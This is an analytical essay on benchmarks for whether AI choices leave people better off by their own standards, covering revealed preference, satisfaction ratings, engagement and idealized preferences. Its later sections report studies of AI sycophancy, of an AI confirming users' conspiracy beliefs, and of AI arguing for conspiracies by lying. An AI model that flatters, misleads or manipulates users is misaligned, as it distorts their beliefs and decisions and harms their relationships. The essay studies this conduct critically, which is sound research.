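*Beyond Revealed Preference* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2008) defines what is better for a person using only their choices, without guessing at their goals. Its criterion is that x is better than y for a person if they never choose y when x is available, regardless of conditions such as the time of day, the order of the options and which one is the default. These conditions can affect what people pick, but the criterion doesn't count them as part of what people get.

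The criterion never produces a cycle in which x is better than y, y is better than z, and z is better than x. It also never ranks an available option above the one a person chose. If Ana picks job A even once when job B is available, job B can't rank above job A. Bernheim and Rangel prove that no other criterion with the second property ranks more pairs of options.

By this criterion, therefore, letting the person decide is never worse than letting an AI decide, unless someone first removes some of the person's choices from the evidence. At best, the AI's choice is equally good, or the criterion can't compare it with the person's.

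The criterion leaves many options unranked. If Ana would accept job A after a family dinner and job B after a career fair, neither job counts as better. Bernheim and Rangel describe someone who takes strawberry jam when there is only one other flavor, but takes nothing when there are thirty. Under the criterion, taking the jam and taking nothing are both defensible choices from the thirty. The criterion can also give partial answers. Bernheim considers someone who would pay at most $3 to $5 for an object, depending on how the question is put. An AI that bought it for them would make them better off at $2 and worse off at $6, but the criterion gives no answer at $4.

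The same thing happens when people plan one thing and do another. Someone may prefer the salad when ordering a day ahead and the burger when lunch arrives. Bernheim and Rangel point out that one could equally say that people appreciate a reward properly only when it is in front of them as that the earlier choice shows what they really want, which is what many people would say. Asking the person to decide between the two choices doesn't help much. If Ana tells her assistant on Sunday to overrule whatever she orders on Friday, she is making another choice at a distance, which can't show that such choices are the better guide.

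Bernheim and Rangel allow a choice to be set aside when the person misunderstood the options. American visitors to Britain sometimes step into the road after looking only to the left, although the traffic comes from the right, and nobody infers from this that they want to be hit by a car. On this account, a choice is a mistake if the person misunderstood the options and chooses differently when they understand them. Evidence of the misunderstanding can come from something other than the choice itself, such as a test of what the person knew.

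Bernheim later made the point by distinguishing two kinds of judgment. In his example, Norma prefers bananas to apples and apples to pears. She chooses a yellow box over a red one because she remembers bananas in it, but the yellow box contains pears and the red one contains apples. She was wrong about what was in the boxes but not about which fruit she prefers. He argues that behavioral economics has found many errors like Norma's about the boxes, but none in people's judgments about what they like. An analyst who claims that someone likes a thing "too much" is only disagreeing with them about what makes a good life.

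An AI that knows what is in the boxes has a fairly clear justification for choosing the red one, since that would be better than Norma's choice by her own lights. The justification is weaker when the misunderstanding is a matter of degree. For example, Ana may know that job B means sixty hours a week and still have little idea what that is like.

### Letting people revise their choices

Another way to find mistakes is to show people that their choices conflict and see what they change. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, did this in three stages with 110 subjects, mostly undergraduates at Ohio State University.

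In the first stage, the subjects read abstract rules for choosing between lotteries and decided, for each rule, whether to let it choose for them or to choose for themselves. Six of the rules were standard axioms of decision theory. Transitivity, for example, requires someone who picks A over B and B over C to pick A over C. Independence of irrelevant alternatives requires someone who picks A from A, B and C to still pick A when C is removed. Nielsen and Rehbeck also included the opposite of each axiom, to check that subjects weren't just agreeing with everything. In the second stage, the subjects made 33 lottery choices in which people tend to break the axioms. In the third, they saw each conflict between a rule they had adopted and their own choices, and could change the choices, drop the rule, do both, or change nothing. Every stage could affect their pay.

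About 85% of subjects wanted any given axiom used to make choices for them, compared with about 10% for its opposite. But those who had adopted an axiom still broke it 30% of the time, compared with 24% for those who hadn't, a difference that was not statistically significant. When subjects saw their violations, they changed their lottery choices to fit the axiom in 47% of cases, dropped the axiom in 13%, and left both unchanged in 37%.

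Nielsen and Rehbeck interpret the 47% of choices that subjects revised to fit their chosen axioms as mistakes by the subjects' own standards. If that is right, an AI that had quietly enforced those axioms would have made the same correction that subjects later made themselves about half the time. In most of the other cases, subjects kept both the axiom and the choice that broke it, so it is unclear what the AI should have done.

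A re-analysis by Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), *Reconsidering mistakes*, suggests that the result is narrower. It covered the conflicts that subjects had resolved either by changing their choices or by dropping the rule. Subjects changed their choices in 79% of these cases for the standard axioms, compared with 36% for the opposite rules. But when Bayle and colleagues took the axioms one at a time and accounted for repeated observations of the same people, only transitivity and irrelevant alternatives showed a clear difference. Their own online experiment with 451 people confirmed the finding for irrelevant alternatives, with smaller effects.

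The most awkward results are for the independence axiom, which forbids the reversals in Ellis and Huang's lottery questions. In Nielsen and Rehbeck's separate online study of it, subjects changed 31% of their conflicting choices to fit the axiom. Subjects who had adopted the opposite rule also changed 31% of their conflicting choices to fit that rule. Subjects may therefore have made some of these changes because they wanted to be consistent with whatever they had just endorsed.

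Psychologists had already found it hard to persuade people to accept the independence axiom. In 1974, Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky tested people on the Allais paradox, a pair of lottery choices in which many people violate the axiom. Mindermann and Armstrong cite the study because the subjects disagreed about which answers were rational, and some changed their minds when the experimenters argued for one side. Bayle and colleagues emphasize that violations persisted even after people read arguments for the axiom, and that Humphrey and Kruse found the same in 2024.

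Other researchers put more weight on revised choices. In *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020) show people the inconsistencies in their choices between risky options and treat what they choose afterward as the better measure of their attitude to risk. A revision is better evidence of a mistake than an observer's theory, because it shows what the person wants after seeing more of the implications of their choices, and the standard is their own. But people also make the second choice in particular circumstances, including the presence of an experimenter who has just pointed out a conflict. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) notes that the existing methods all involve some "education" or "preaching". An assistant that asked Ana to reconsider would have the same problem, especially if she knew which job it favored.

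### When longer use means less value

AI systems most often observe small choices, such as whether to watch another video. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) built a mathematical model of a platform whose only goal is to make its users happy and which measures its success by how long they stay. They compare the platform to a party host who sees that a guest has finished the potato chips and refills the bowl, although the guest hoped someone would take it away.

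In the model, each user has two decision-makers. System 1 is impulsive and reacts only to the item in front of it. System 2 looks ahead, and it decides whether to open the platform at all. Four quantities determine what happens:

- v̄ is the average value of an item to system 2, for as long as it wants more.
- W is the value of what the user could be doing instead, per item.
- q is the probability, after each item, that system 2 still wants more.
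- p is the probability that an item hooks system 1, so that the user moves on to the next one without deciding to. Kleinberg and colleagues call this "moreishness".

A visit has two phases. In the first, system 2 wants to be there. This lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average, and each is worth v̄ − W. In the second, system 2 has had enough, but the user can't leave until an item fails to hook system 1. This lasts p/(1 − p) items on average, and each costs the user W. The expected length of a visit is therefore

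1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

and its expected value to the user is

(v̄ − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If the second expression is negative, system 2 stays away and the length is zero. Suppose that v̄ is 2 and W is 1:

| Content | q | p | Items per visit | Value to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Holds system 2's interest for longer | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Somewhat moreish | 0.8 | 1/2 | 6 | 4 |
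| Very moreish | 0.8 | 3/4 | 8 | 2 |
| As moreish as the user will tolerate | 0.8 | 5/6 | 10 | 0 |

A visit of ten items can be worth 10 or 0 to the user, and the platform can't tell which from the visit's length. If the platform can change only p, it will keep raising p because visits keep getting longer. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that visits are longest at the point where the user gains nothing from them. Slightly beyond that point, the user quits altogether, and the platform suddenly loses one of its most engaged users for no apparent reason.

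In the model, making content more moreish can help the user up to a point, if the items that hook system 1 are also more valuable to system 2. System 2 alone decides whether to visit, so that decision carries information that the length of a visit doesn't. But a user who keeps coming back has shown only that visiting is no worse for them than staying away.

The model is theoretical, so it shows how engagement and value can diverge, but not how often they do. Kleinberg and colleagues also make a normative assumption by treating system 2's preferences as the user's actual preferences. Bernheim objects to making this a general rule. Many cultures value living in the moment, and he wonders whether economists who always side with the patient self are "successful workaholics" who think everyone else should be more like them. The assumption is easier to accept about someone who scrolls until two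 in the morning and regrets it than about someone who stays too long at a party.

### Choices that are wrong under almost any goal

An observer can recognize some choices as mistakes while assuming almost nothing about what the person wants. Suppose two health insurance plans are identical except that one has a deductible of $1,000, the amount a patient pays before the insurer starts to contribute, and the other has a deductible of $500 but costs $600 more a year in premiums. The lower deductible saves at most $500, so people who choose it lose between $100 and $600 a year, depending on how much care they need. They end up with less money however cautious they are and whatever they expect about their health.

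In *Choose to Lose* (2017), Saurabh Bhargava, George Loewenstein and Justin Sydnor studied the health plans that 23,894 employees of an American company chose from a real menu of this kind. Nearly every plan with a lower deductible cost more in all circumstances than an otherwise identical plan with a high deductible. Most employees chose one of the worse plans, and the excess cost came to 24% of their premiums. Employees with low incomes were more likely to choose a worse plan, and most people did not switch to a better one the following year.

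Even here, calling the choice a mistake assumes that employees would not knowingly pay extra to avoid large, unexpected bills. Bhargava and colleagues tested this with hypothetical choices and found that the main cause was a poor understanding of insurance, rather than the length of the menu or an informed dislike of high deductibles. The choices would therefore also count as mistakes on Bernheim and Rangel's account, since people made them while misunderstanding insurance and chose differently when they understood it.

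People also endorse the rule against picking a plainly worse lottery. In Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment, 90% of subjects adopted it, more than adopted any other axiom, and 85% of those then broke it. Bayle and colleagues found no clear evidence that subjects saw these violations as mistakes when they had the chance to revise their choices. They suggest that people may fail to recognize a violation of a complicated rule even when someone shows it to them. That explanation is more plausible than a taste for worse lotteries.

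An assistant could pick better health plans than most of these employees did, using simple arithmetic and the assumption that they prefer more money to less. It couldn't choose between Ana's jobs this way, because job A is better for seeing her family and job B pays more.

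## Reported satisfaction: asking people afterward

When no calculation can settle which job is better for Ana, she can take one and say later how it turned out. Reported satisfaction is the score she gives it, such as 8 out of 10 for job A after a year.

This benchmark is appealing because Ana judges her own choices afterward, so nobody needs a mistake model to identify her errors. By then she also knows things she could only guess at when she signed the contract, such as what a sixty-hour week is like. Unlike predicted choice, the benchmark allows an AI to do better than the person. Suppose Ana would choose job A, but after a year in either job she would rate A at 8 and B at 9. An AI that chose B for her would do better by one point.

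Reported satisfaction is also easy to apply. AI companies invite users to give answers a thumbs up or thumbs down, and they have long used people's ratings to train their models. They therefore already train many AI systems for some version of reported satisfaction, though usually for what people say within minutes rather than after a year.

### The option nobody reports on

Ana will rate only the job she takes, but the comparison needs ratings of both. An 8 for job A means she chose well if she would have given job B a 6, but poorly if she would have given it a 9. A low rating is just as hard to interpret, because a job she rates at 4 could still be the better choice if she would have rated the other at 2.

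Asking Ana to imagine the other job only gives a forecast. Ratings from people who took jobs like job B don't help much either, since people who accept demanding jobs probably enjoy them more than she would. The usual solution is to assign people to options at random. Two large groups are then alike on average, so a later difference in their satisfaction must come from what they were assigned.

The economist Steven Levitt invited people who couldn't make up their minds to toss a virtual coin on a website. One side meant making a change and the other meant leaving things as they were. *To Change, or Not to Change?* (2016), a summary by the National Bureau of Economic Research, reports that their questions ranged from divorce to hair color. Visitors tossed the coin more than 20,000 times, and many were willing to let the result influence them. Levitt surveyed them two months and six months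 later.

Levitt (2021), in *Heads or Tails*, found that people facing important decisions, such as whether to quit a job or end a relationship, were more likely to make a change if a coin toss instructed them to change than if it instructed them to stay put. Those instructed to change were also more satisfied with their decisions and happier six months later.

People who made an important change were substantially happier at both surveys, whichever way the coin had landed, but Levitt points out that the change need not be the cause. They may have had better jobs to go to, for example. The coin toss matters because its result couldn't depend on people's prospects.

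Since not everyone obeyed the coin, the gap between the two groups understates what a change did for those who did obey. The standard correction is

effect of changing = difference in average happiness ÷ difference in the share who changed

Suppose, with invented figures, that 55% of people made a change when the coin toss favored it, compared with 45% when the toss went against it, and that everyone whose toss favored change ended up 0.2 points happier on average than everyone else. The toss altered the decision of one person in ten, so those people gained an average of about 2 points each. This assumes that the toss affects happiness only through the decision, which could be wrong if people who quit because of a coin toss blame themselves less when things go badly.

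On this benchmark, an adviser who told all of these people to make their important change would have scored higher than one who told them all to change nothing. Levitt suggests that people may be too cautious about life-changing choices. But his subjects were undecided enough to consult a coin, so the result is weak evidence about someone who already leans one way, as Ana does. The surveys also missed anyone who didn't reply. And Ana can't work out from an average which job she would rate higher. Researchers can test an AI adviser in much the same way. A British trial of AI advice did so, using well-being as its outcome.

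### Liking what one has

Random assignment can show which option people report liking more, but they may like it because they have it rather than for its merits. In *Decisions and Revisions* (2002), the psychologists Daniel Gilbert and Jane Ebert had photographers choose which of their own prints to keep. Those who could still change their minds liked their prints less than those whose choice was final, although photographers expected no difference. An assistant could therefore raise Ana's later ratings by making its choices hard to undo, which she would not want it to do.

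People will even defend choices they never made, which psychologists call choice blindness. In *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task* (2005), Johansson, Hall and colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to choose the more attractive one. The experimenter then handed them the photograph they had picked and asked them to explain their choice. In a few trials, he used sleight of hand to give them the rejected photograph instead. Participants noticed at most about a quarter of these swaps. The rest of the time, they gave reasons for preferring the face they had rejected, and some mentioned features, such as earrings, that their original choice didn't have.

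In later work by the same group, people who had accepted a swapped photograph became more likely to pick that face when they saw the pair again. This is an induced preference. The participants came to prefer the face because they believed they already did, without anyone arguing for it or improving it.

Choice blindness about strangers' faces is weak evidence about jobs, because people care little about them and Ana would notice if she got a different job from the one she chose. It is better evidence about the small choices that people are most likely to hand to an assistant, such as a film for the evening or a brand of coffee. Ana's satisfaction with the coffee may show only that she thinks it is what she asked for. People may also be more satisfied with a choice because they made it themselves, which would bias their reports against the assistant's choices.

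### Better off in whose judgment, and when

Adaptation is a problem for the phrase "better off, as judged by themselves", which Sunstein and Richard Thaler used in *Nudge* (2008), because it doesn't specify when people do the judging or in what frame of mind. The economist Robert Sugden argues that the book switches between two meanings of the phrase.

On one meaning, a person's choices are judged by their latent preferences, which are what they would choose with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control. This standard applies to almost every decision, since nobody has all of these. But it is a poor answer to the charge of paternalism, because the actual person may disagree. Suppose a man eats a fatty diet for years and then has a heart attack. Experts can say that a better-informed version of him would have eaten differently, but he thought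 his diet was sensible at the time.

On the other meaning, people already disapprove of what they are doing. Thaler once took away a bowl of cashews when he saw his guests filling up on them before dinner, and they thanked him. Sugden accepts that the phrase makes sense in such cases but doubts that they are common. He imagines asking Jane, who is overweight and usually takes the cream cake in a cafeteria, why she ignores expert advice. She might admit that she can't resist the cake. He guesses that more people would say that they love cake and don't want to live to a great age, or that their grandparents were fat and lived long lives.

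Sunstein answered with an online survey and concluded that many people agree they have self-control problems. Sugden replies that the survey made it very easy to agree, because it asked about any self-control problem, large or small, in any part of life. He would prefer to count how many people use tools that restrain them. His example is a British betting firm with 2.7 million online users, where a "panic button" locked about 3,000 accounts a week. If nobody used the button twice, that would be roughly 6% of users a year. Most users evidently didn't want this kind of help, but those who did are too many to ignore.

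Sunstein also distinguishes three kinds of case. In the first, people already have a clear preference, and a nudge helps them act on it by giving them information or reminding them of something they meant to do. In the second, a nudge helps people overcome a self-control problem. In the third and hardest, people would be content with the result of more than one nudge, or the nudge itself shapes what they later prefer.

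Collins (2018), in *Nudging and the problem of context dependent preferences*, quotes Sunstein's main example of this last kind. Mary's health insurer offers a cheap Bronze plan and a Gold plan that costs more and covers more. Mary would prefer whichever plan she had been automatically enrolled in, and would have no interest in switching.

Some invented ratings show what this does to the benchmark:

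| | Her rating of Bronze | Her rating of Gold |
|---|---|---|
| Mary after a year on Bronze | 8 | 6 |
| Mary after a year on Gold | 5 | 7 |

Suppose an assistant puts Mary on Gold and asks a year later whether she is better off than she would have been on Bronze. She says yes, by two points. If it had put her on Bronze, she would have said she was better off there, also by two points. The assistant passes the test whichever one it picks, so passing is not evidence of skill.

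The cost formula avoids this problem by comparing the ratings Mary would give each plan after having it, which favor Bronze over Gold by 8 to 7. But her experience would differ under each plan, and so might her use of the scale. A year of Gold's generous coverage could raise her standards, in which case Gold might be the better plan even though she would rate it lower. Levitt's comparison similarly depends on a given score meaning the same thing to people who changed their lives as to those who didn't.

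Asking Mary beforehand can give yet another answer. Suppose she would have chosen Bronze if asked in advance, but the assistant enrolls her in Gold and she later approves. Both judgments are hers, so "by her own lights" doesn't settle which one should count. It is reasonable to prefer the later one, since she has more experience, if she has learned what the coverage is worth. It is less reasonable if she has only got used to it, and her answer may sound the same in either case.

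The later judgment isn't always stable, either. In another of Sunstein's examples, Thomas is unsure whether to have an operation. He follows his doctor's advice to have it if the doctor emphasizes what he could lose by refusing, and follows advice not to have it if the doctor emphasizes what he could lose by going ahead. Sunstein says that Thomas will be content either way. Sugden objects that the doctor hasn't given Thomas a settled new preference, because Thomas might wish he had decided differently if he looked at a medical website with the opposite emphasis shortly before surgery. Anyone basing a standard on Thomas's judgment would have to choose which of these moments counts.

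Sunstein accepts that the phrase doesn't identify a single best nudge for Mary or Thomas. He thinks someone must then look directly at their welfare, or at what informed people tend to pick when they choose actively. He maintains that the phrase still limits what an institution may do, which seems right. A plan that Mary would complain about after a year fails the test, even if several others pass. Reported satisfaction can therefore rule out options that people never come to accept, but it is hard to use for ranking the rest.

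### Advisers that earn approval by agreeing

Mary's insurer can influence her only through the default, but an AI can talk to the person before, during and after the choice. Ruan (2026) warns in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* that a system can become highly effective at "satisfying wants it helps to induce". The best-studied way for an AI to win approval is sycophancy, which means agreeing with users or flattering them when an honest adviser would not.

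In a live experiment, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*) had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with an AI. They randomly assigned each person to a sycophantic version or one that didn't simply endorse what the person had done. After eight rounds of conversation, people who had talked to the sycophantic version rated themselves 25% higher on how right they had been and were 10% less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated the quality of its responses 9% higher, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again.

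The adviser had changed the standard by which people judged it, since someone who has become surer they were right will naturally think well of advice that said so. In a second experiment, 804 people read about invented disputes in which other readers had judged the person to be in the wrong. The effects on their judgment were larger, and they too rated the sycophantic response about 9% higher.

In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) found that people didn't tire of a sycophantic AI over three weeks, even though repeated conversations might have let them see through its flattery. The study followed 1,364 Americans. Those with an AI had 12 conversations about personal matters with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging version, while a control group had none. The researchers chose topics where approval could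 do harm, such as neglecting sleep or refusing to help someone. Compared with the neutral group, people with the sycophantic version found it more helpful, felt better after talking to it and intended more strongly to act on its advice. They also felt increasingly understood by it.

But they reported less satisfaction with their interactions with other people, at 5.51 on a seven-point scale compared with 5.70 in the neutral group. They spent no less time with others. The gap seems to have come from comparing other people with the AI, which made participants feel almost as well understood as the people in their lives did. The effect is small and comes from an exploratory measure, so it needs confirmation. It does show that the result can depend on the question, since people's answers favored the sycophantic AI when they were asked about the conversations but the neutral one when they were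 asked about the rest of their social lives.

Ibrahim and colleagues also let 500 other people try all three versions without labels and choose one to continue with. They chose the sycophantic version 54.6% of the time, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who chose it tended to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, but they were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice. This makes a lack of alternatives a less likely explanation for the ratings, although each trial lasted only three exchanges.

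### Accuracy and approval

If sycophantic advice were also good advice, its high ratings would be no cause for concern. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, compared accuracy with approval by giving one model, GPT-5.4-mini, four sets of instructions. The "objective" version had to put accuracy before agreement while remaining respectful. Two versions had instructions to be mildly or strongly sycophantic, and the baseline had no special instructions. On ordinary knowledge questions, all four got between 53% and 55% right. The differences appeared when a simulated user kept defending a wrong answer. Separately, 200 people each discussed three policy questions, such as whether a four-day week should become standard, with one of the versions and rated it out of 5:

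| Version | Accuracy under pressure | Average satisfaction |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | 81.9% | 3.76 |
| Baseline | 59.6% | 4.41 |
| Mildly sycophantic | 44.7% | No significant difference from baseline |
| Strongly sycophantic | 8.7% | No significant difference from baseline |

People were least satisfied with the version that best resisted pressure to give wrong answers. They also found it less respectful than the others and trusted it less than the baseline. Their satisfaction didn't clearly differ between the baseline and a version that gave way almost every time.

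These ratings don't show that people prefer wrong answers, because the raters never saw the accuracy test and the policy questions they discussed have no agreed answers. The objective version may also have seemed colder, and Naveed and Fain didn't vary its tone separately from its willingness to disagree. In a further study, 198 people each used one of the four versions to get feedback on their emails. The emails improved by similar amounts in every group, so the more agreeable assistant didn't clearly leave anyone worse off on that task. The safest conclusion is that a satisfaction score can fall when an AI becomes more reliable, and that developers who looked only at the score would see a reason to undo the improvement.

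### Ratings before and after people act

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied ordinary use of Claude by running AI classifiers on 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. They looked for conversations that could "disempower" users by giving them false beliefs, replacing their value judgments with the AI's, or leading them to act against their own values. For example, a user who asks Claude to write a breakup message and sends it unchanged risks acting against their own values. Because the definition relies on the user's own values, it is close to a test of whether the AI served people by their own lights.

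Severe cases were rare. The most common, a severe risk of false beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations. Moderate or severe risks of any kind were concentrated in personal matters. They appeared in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle and under 1% of those on software development.

To find out what users thought of such conversations, Sharma and colleagues turned to a separate sample of more than 500,000 that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. They compared the share of positive ratings with the average for all rated conversations:

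| What was at stake | Ratings when there was only a risk | Ratings when there were signs of actual harm |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about the world | Above average | Above average |
| Value judgments | Above average | Well below average |
| Actions | Above average | Well below average |

Ratings turned negative for people who had acted on the AI's guidance or adopted its values and showed signs that this had gone wrong. Some users had sent messages written by Claude to partners or relatives and regretted it, with remarks such as "it wasn't me". The negative ratings suggest that people notice bad advice once they have lived with the result, which would support using reported satisfaction as a measure, but part of the drop is circular. The classifiers often recognized harm by the user's expressions of regret, and people who express regret are unlikely to give a thumbs up. The figures also leave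 out users who regretted something and never came back to say so.

False beliefs are a more serious problem for the benchmark. Some users became convinced of conspiracies that Claude had confirmed, and acted on them by ending relationships or canceling subscriptions. Most still believed in the conspiracies when the conversation ended, and ratings of such conversations stayed above average. Waiting for the consequences didn't correct these ratings, because the users interpreted the consequences through the false belief. Someone who leaves a partner over an imaginary plot may be satisfied with that decision for years.

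The comparison is also limited because each rating applies to a whole conversation, nobody knows how the same user would have rated a different answer, and people who leave ratings may not be typical. Sharma and colleagues also tested whether ratings pass this bias on to new models. They used a preference model, which scores answers during training partly by what people tend to like, to pick the best of up to 32 answers to each of 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering replies. The share of disempowering answers hardly changed. Training with such a model would probably not make the problem much worse, but it wouldn't remove it.

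### How far an AI can shift what people want

How much this matters depends on how easily an AI can change people's minds. The best measurements concern political opinions. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The second used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36, or 21 points.

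The small covert effect is reassuring about assistants that slip opinions into conversations about other things. Advice about a job is more like the open conversation, because Ana raises the subject herself and wants to hear the arguments. She also knows far more about her own life than most people know about economic policy, which should make her harder to persuade. So the 21-point effect suggests that a direct conversation can matter a great deal, but it is less useful as an estimate for her case.

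People don't reliably rate an AI lower for misleading them. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with an AI. The AI argued either for or against the theory and was free to lie. It could shift belief substantially in both directions. Participants it had argued into the theory rated it more informative and collaborative than did those it had argued out of it, and they reported more trust in AI. Later corrections reversed the change in belief, and instructing the AI to use only accurate information made it much less able to promote the theories. An honest adviser is therefore less likely to win this kind of approval, but the approval alone can't show that the adviser was honest.

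Opinions that an adviser persuades people to hold also fade. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), a conversation with an AI shifted people's attitudes by 12.9 percentage points, measured immediately afterward. When the researchers contacted the same people again in September 2026, the shift was 1.9 points. This is a good reason to ask people about a choice long after the adviser has stopped talking, and to distrust ratings they give on the spot.

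Waiting works less well when the choice is hard to reverse. If an assistant talks Ana into job B, its influence on her opinion may mostly fade within months, but she can sign the contract within days. A year later, she may be content with job B because she has got used to it, and by then nobody can ask the Ana who would have taken job A.

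## Idealized preferences: what the person would want if better informed

If Ana could know beforehand what both jobs would be like, she wouldn't have to wait a year to find out how one suits her. An idealized-preference standard scores the jobs by what she would want if she had that knowledge. In the simplest version, one option is better for someone than another if they would prefer it when fully informed and thinking clearly.

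The idea goes back at least to the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick, who wanted the person choosing to have "a perfect forecast, emotional as well as intellectual". To have full information about job B, Ana would therefore have to know its salary and hours, and also how she would feel at nine in the evening with two hours of work left. Clear thinking means she makes no errors in working out how to get what she wants.

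Unlike predicted choice, this benchmark allows Ana to be wrong. Unlike reported satisfaction, it gives a score to the job she turns down.

### An ideal self that gives advice

The simplest version, that what is good for a person is whatever she would want if fully informed, fails because a well-informed person has different needs from a less informed one. In a 2013 essay on AI and moral philosophy, Luke Muehlhauser and a co-author who posted as crazy88 give the example of someone who wants to see a film. It would be good for her to look up the times, but a fully informed version of her would already know them and wouldn't want to look.

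The philosopher Peter Railton avoids this problem in *Moral Realism* (1986) by making the ideal self an adviser. He starts with an actual person, A, and imagines A+, a version of A who has complete and vivid knowledge of himself and his surroundings and reasons faultlessly about how to achieve his ends. A+ then says what he would want A to seek if he were in A's place, which may differ from what A+ wants for himself.

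Railton's example is Lonnie, a traveler who feels ill and homesick abroad and craves a tall glass of milk. He is dehydrated without knowing it, and milk would make him worse. Lonnie-Plus, the fully informed version of Lonnie, knows this, and also knows how much Lonnie would dislike drinking clear liquids and what will happen if Lonnie doesn't drink them. He would still want Lonnie to drink them, so they are good for Lonnie and the milk isn't.

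On this account, the liquids are good for Lonnie because of facts about his body, tastes and circumstances, and Lonnie-Plus's advice follows from those facts. An adviser who knows the facts may therefore not need to imagine Lonnie-Plus, just as a doctor could notice the dehydration directly. Railton says that a general theory of how desires change with beliefs would make A+ unnecessary, though nobody has such a theory.

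### Why a person's good must be able to move them

Railton ties a person's good to their own desires to avoid an account that is "intolerably alienating" (quoted in Sobel 2009, *Subjectivism and Idealization*). If something would not appeal to Ana however well she understood it, it is hard to see how it would be good for her. But it can be good for her even if she doesn't want it now. Sobel points out that someone who has never tried butter pecan ice cream may have no desire for it even though it would suit them.

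The connection also works in the other direction. Suppose Ana wonders whether she is right to want job A. If she learned that she would still want it with full information, she would worry less. If she learned that she wouldn't, she might go on wanting it but feel she had a reason not to act on the desire. Railton treats this as a fact about human psychology rather than a requirement of logic.

The philosopher Connie Rosati doubts that a person must care about what an idealized version of herself would want for her. Norlin (1995), reviewing her *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, explains that this idealized adviser may need emotional capacities that the actual person lacks. For example, the adviser must be able to empathize with the person's friends to understand how her blunt remarks hurt them. If the person herself has no empathy, she may not care what this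 adviser wants for her. Similarly, if someone hates chocolate, a recommendation from an imaginary chocolate-obsessed version of herself gives her no reason to order a chocolate pie.

The pie example is easy to handle because Railton's adviser considers the person's actual tastes. The empathy example is harder because the adviser may be unable to understand the options without acquiring empathy. Norlin seems right that whether real people would care about their ideal adviser's wishes is an empirical question.

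Railton also explains why people often know what is good for them without an adviser. Lonnie happens to buy some 7-Up, feels better, and after several similar trips develops a taste for clear drinks when he is ill. Because wants adapt to experience, Railton expects people to be better judges of their own interests than others are, other things being equal. This supports human authority where people get frequent feedback, but less so for choices like Ana's, which people make only a few times. Railton also thinks people commonly go through life without recognizing some of their most fundamental interests.

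### Whether one mind could compare the lives

Sobel defends the full-information view against some critics, but in 1994 he published one of the main objections to it:

1. To rank two lives, the ideal self must know what each would be like to live.
2. For some lives, only experience can provide that knowledge.
3. Living one life can make it impossible to experience another as it would otherwise have been. Someone who has kissed many people can't find out what a different first kiss would have been like.
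4. Erasing the ideal self's memory after each life would keep the experiences separate. But it needs all the memories back to compare them, and suddenly remembering a life may be very different from living it.
5. So there may be no point of view from which one mind could compare all the lives accurately.

Rosati reaches a similar conclusion from the idea that only a certain kind of person can appreciate a given life. She contrasts a life of sympathetic attention to others with one of resolute obtuseness. To fully appreciate both, an adviser would have to change so much between them that it would have no settled personality on which to base a preference.

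Sobel also worried in 1994 that idealization could drive the ideal self insane. He also worried that the ideal self, used to perfection, might see the actual person's limited life the way people see life with severe brain damage, and conclude that the actual person would be better off dead.

The best reply is to require less information. The philosopher Mark Murphy, quoted in the writer Gwern's outline of the debate, *Against utilitarianism*, thinks a theory with a more modest requirement might escape these criticisms. Norlin suggests requiring only what the person is capable of knowing. Stephen Campbell argues that a ranking of lives can be accurate without being perfectly precise, as a ranking of ice cream flavors can. Anton Tupa rejects the second step because he thinks factual knowledge about a life can be enough to evaluate it.

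The objection is a bigger problem for a definition of what is good for someone than for a method of estimating it. Muehlhauser and crazy88 distinguish the two because a definition has to give a plausible answer in every case, while an AI's estimate only has to be good enough for its purpose. Nobody has to live every possible life to help Ana compare two jobs. But under this lower standard, someone must decide how much information is enough, and Ana's preference might be different with slightly more or less.

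### Why correct the desires that make things good?

The philosopher David Enoch asks why anyone who thinks that desires make things good should want to correct them. Sobel sets out the argument, which relies on a comparison with a watch:

1. It makes sense to check a watch's battery because the time doesn't depend on the watch, and a working battery makes the reading more reliable.
2. If the watch's reading determined the time, every reading would be right, and there would be no such reason to check the battery.
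3. According to the full-information view, desires determine what is good for a person, as the watch would determine the time.
4. So there is no reason to correct the desires, unless some things are good for the person whatever they desire.

Enoch grants that corrected desires may give more plausible answers, but he doesn't think this is enough, because people could design many theories to fit the answers they already believe.

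Sobel replies that information corrects the person's picture of an option, and that there are facts about what an option is like even if there are no independent facts about its value. When someone wants a thing only because they misunderstand it, they want something imaginary. Researchers who want to know which ice cream a person likes best might clean her palate between samples and vary the order so that she gets an accurate impression of each flavor. They wouldn't need an opinion about which one she ought to prefer. Enoch was not persuaded, and answered in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*.

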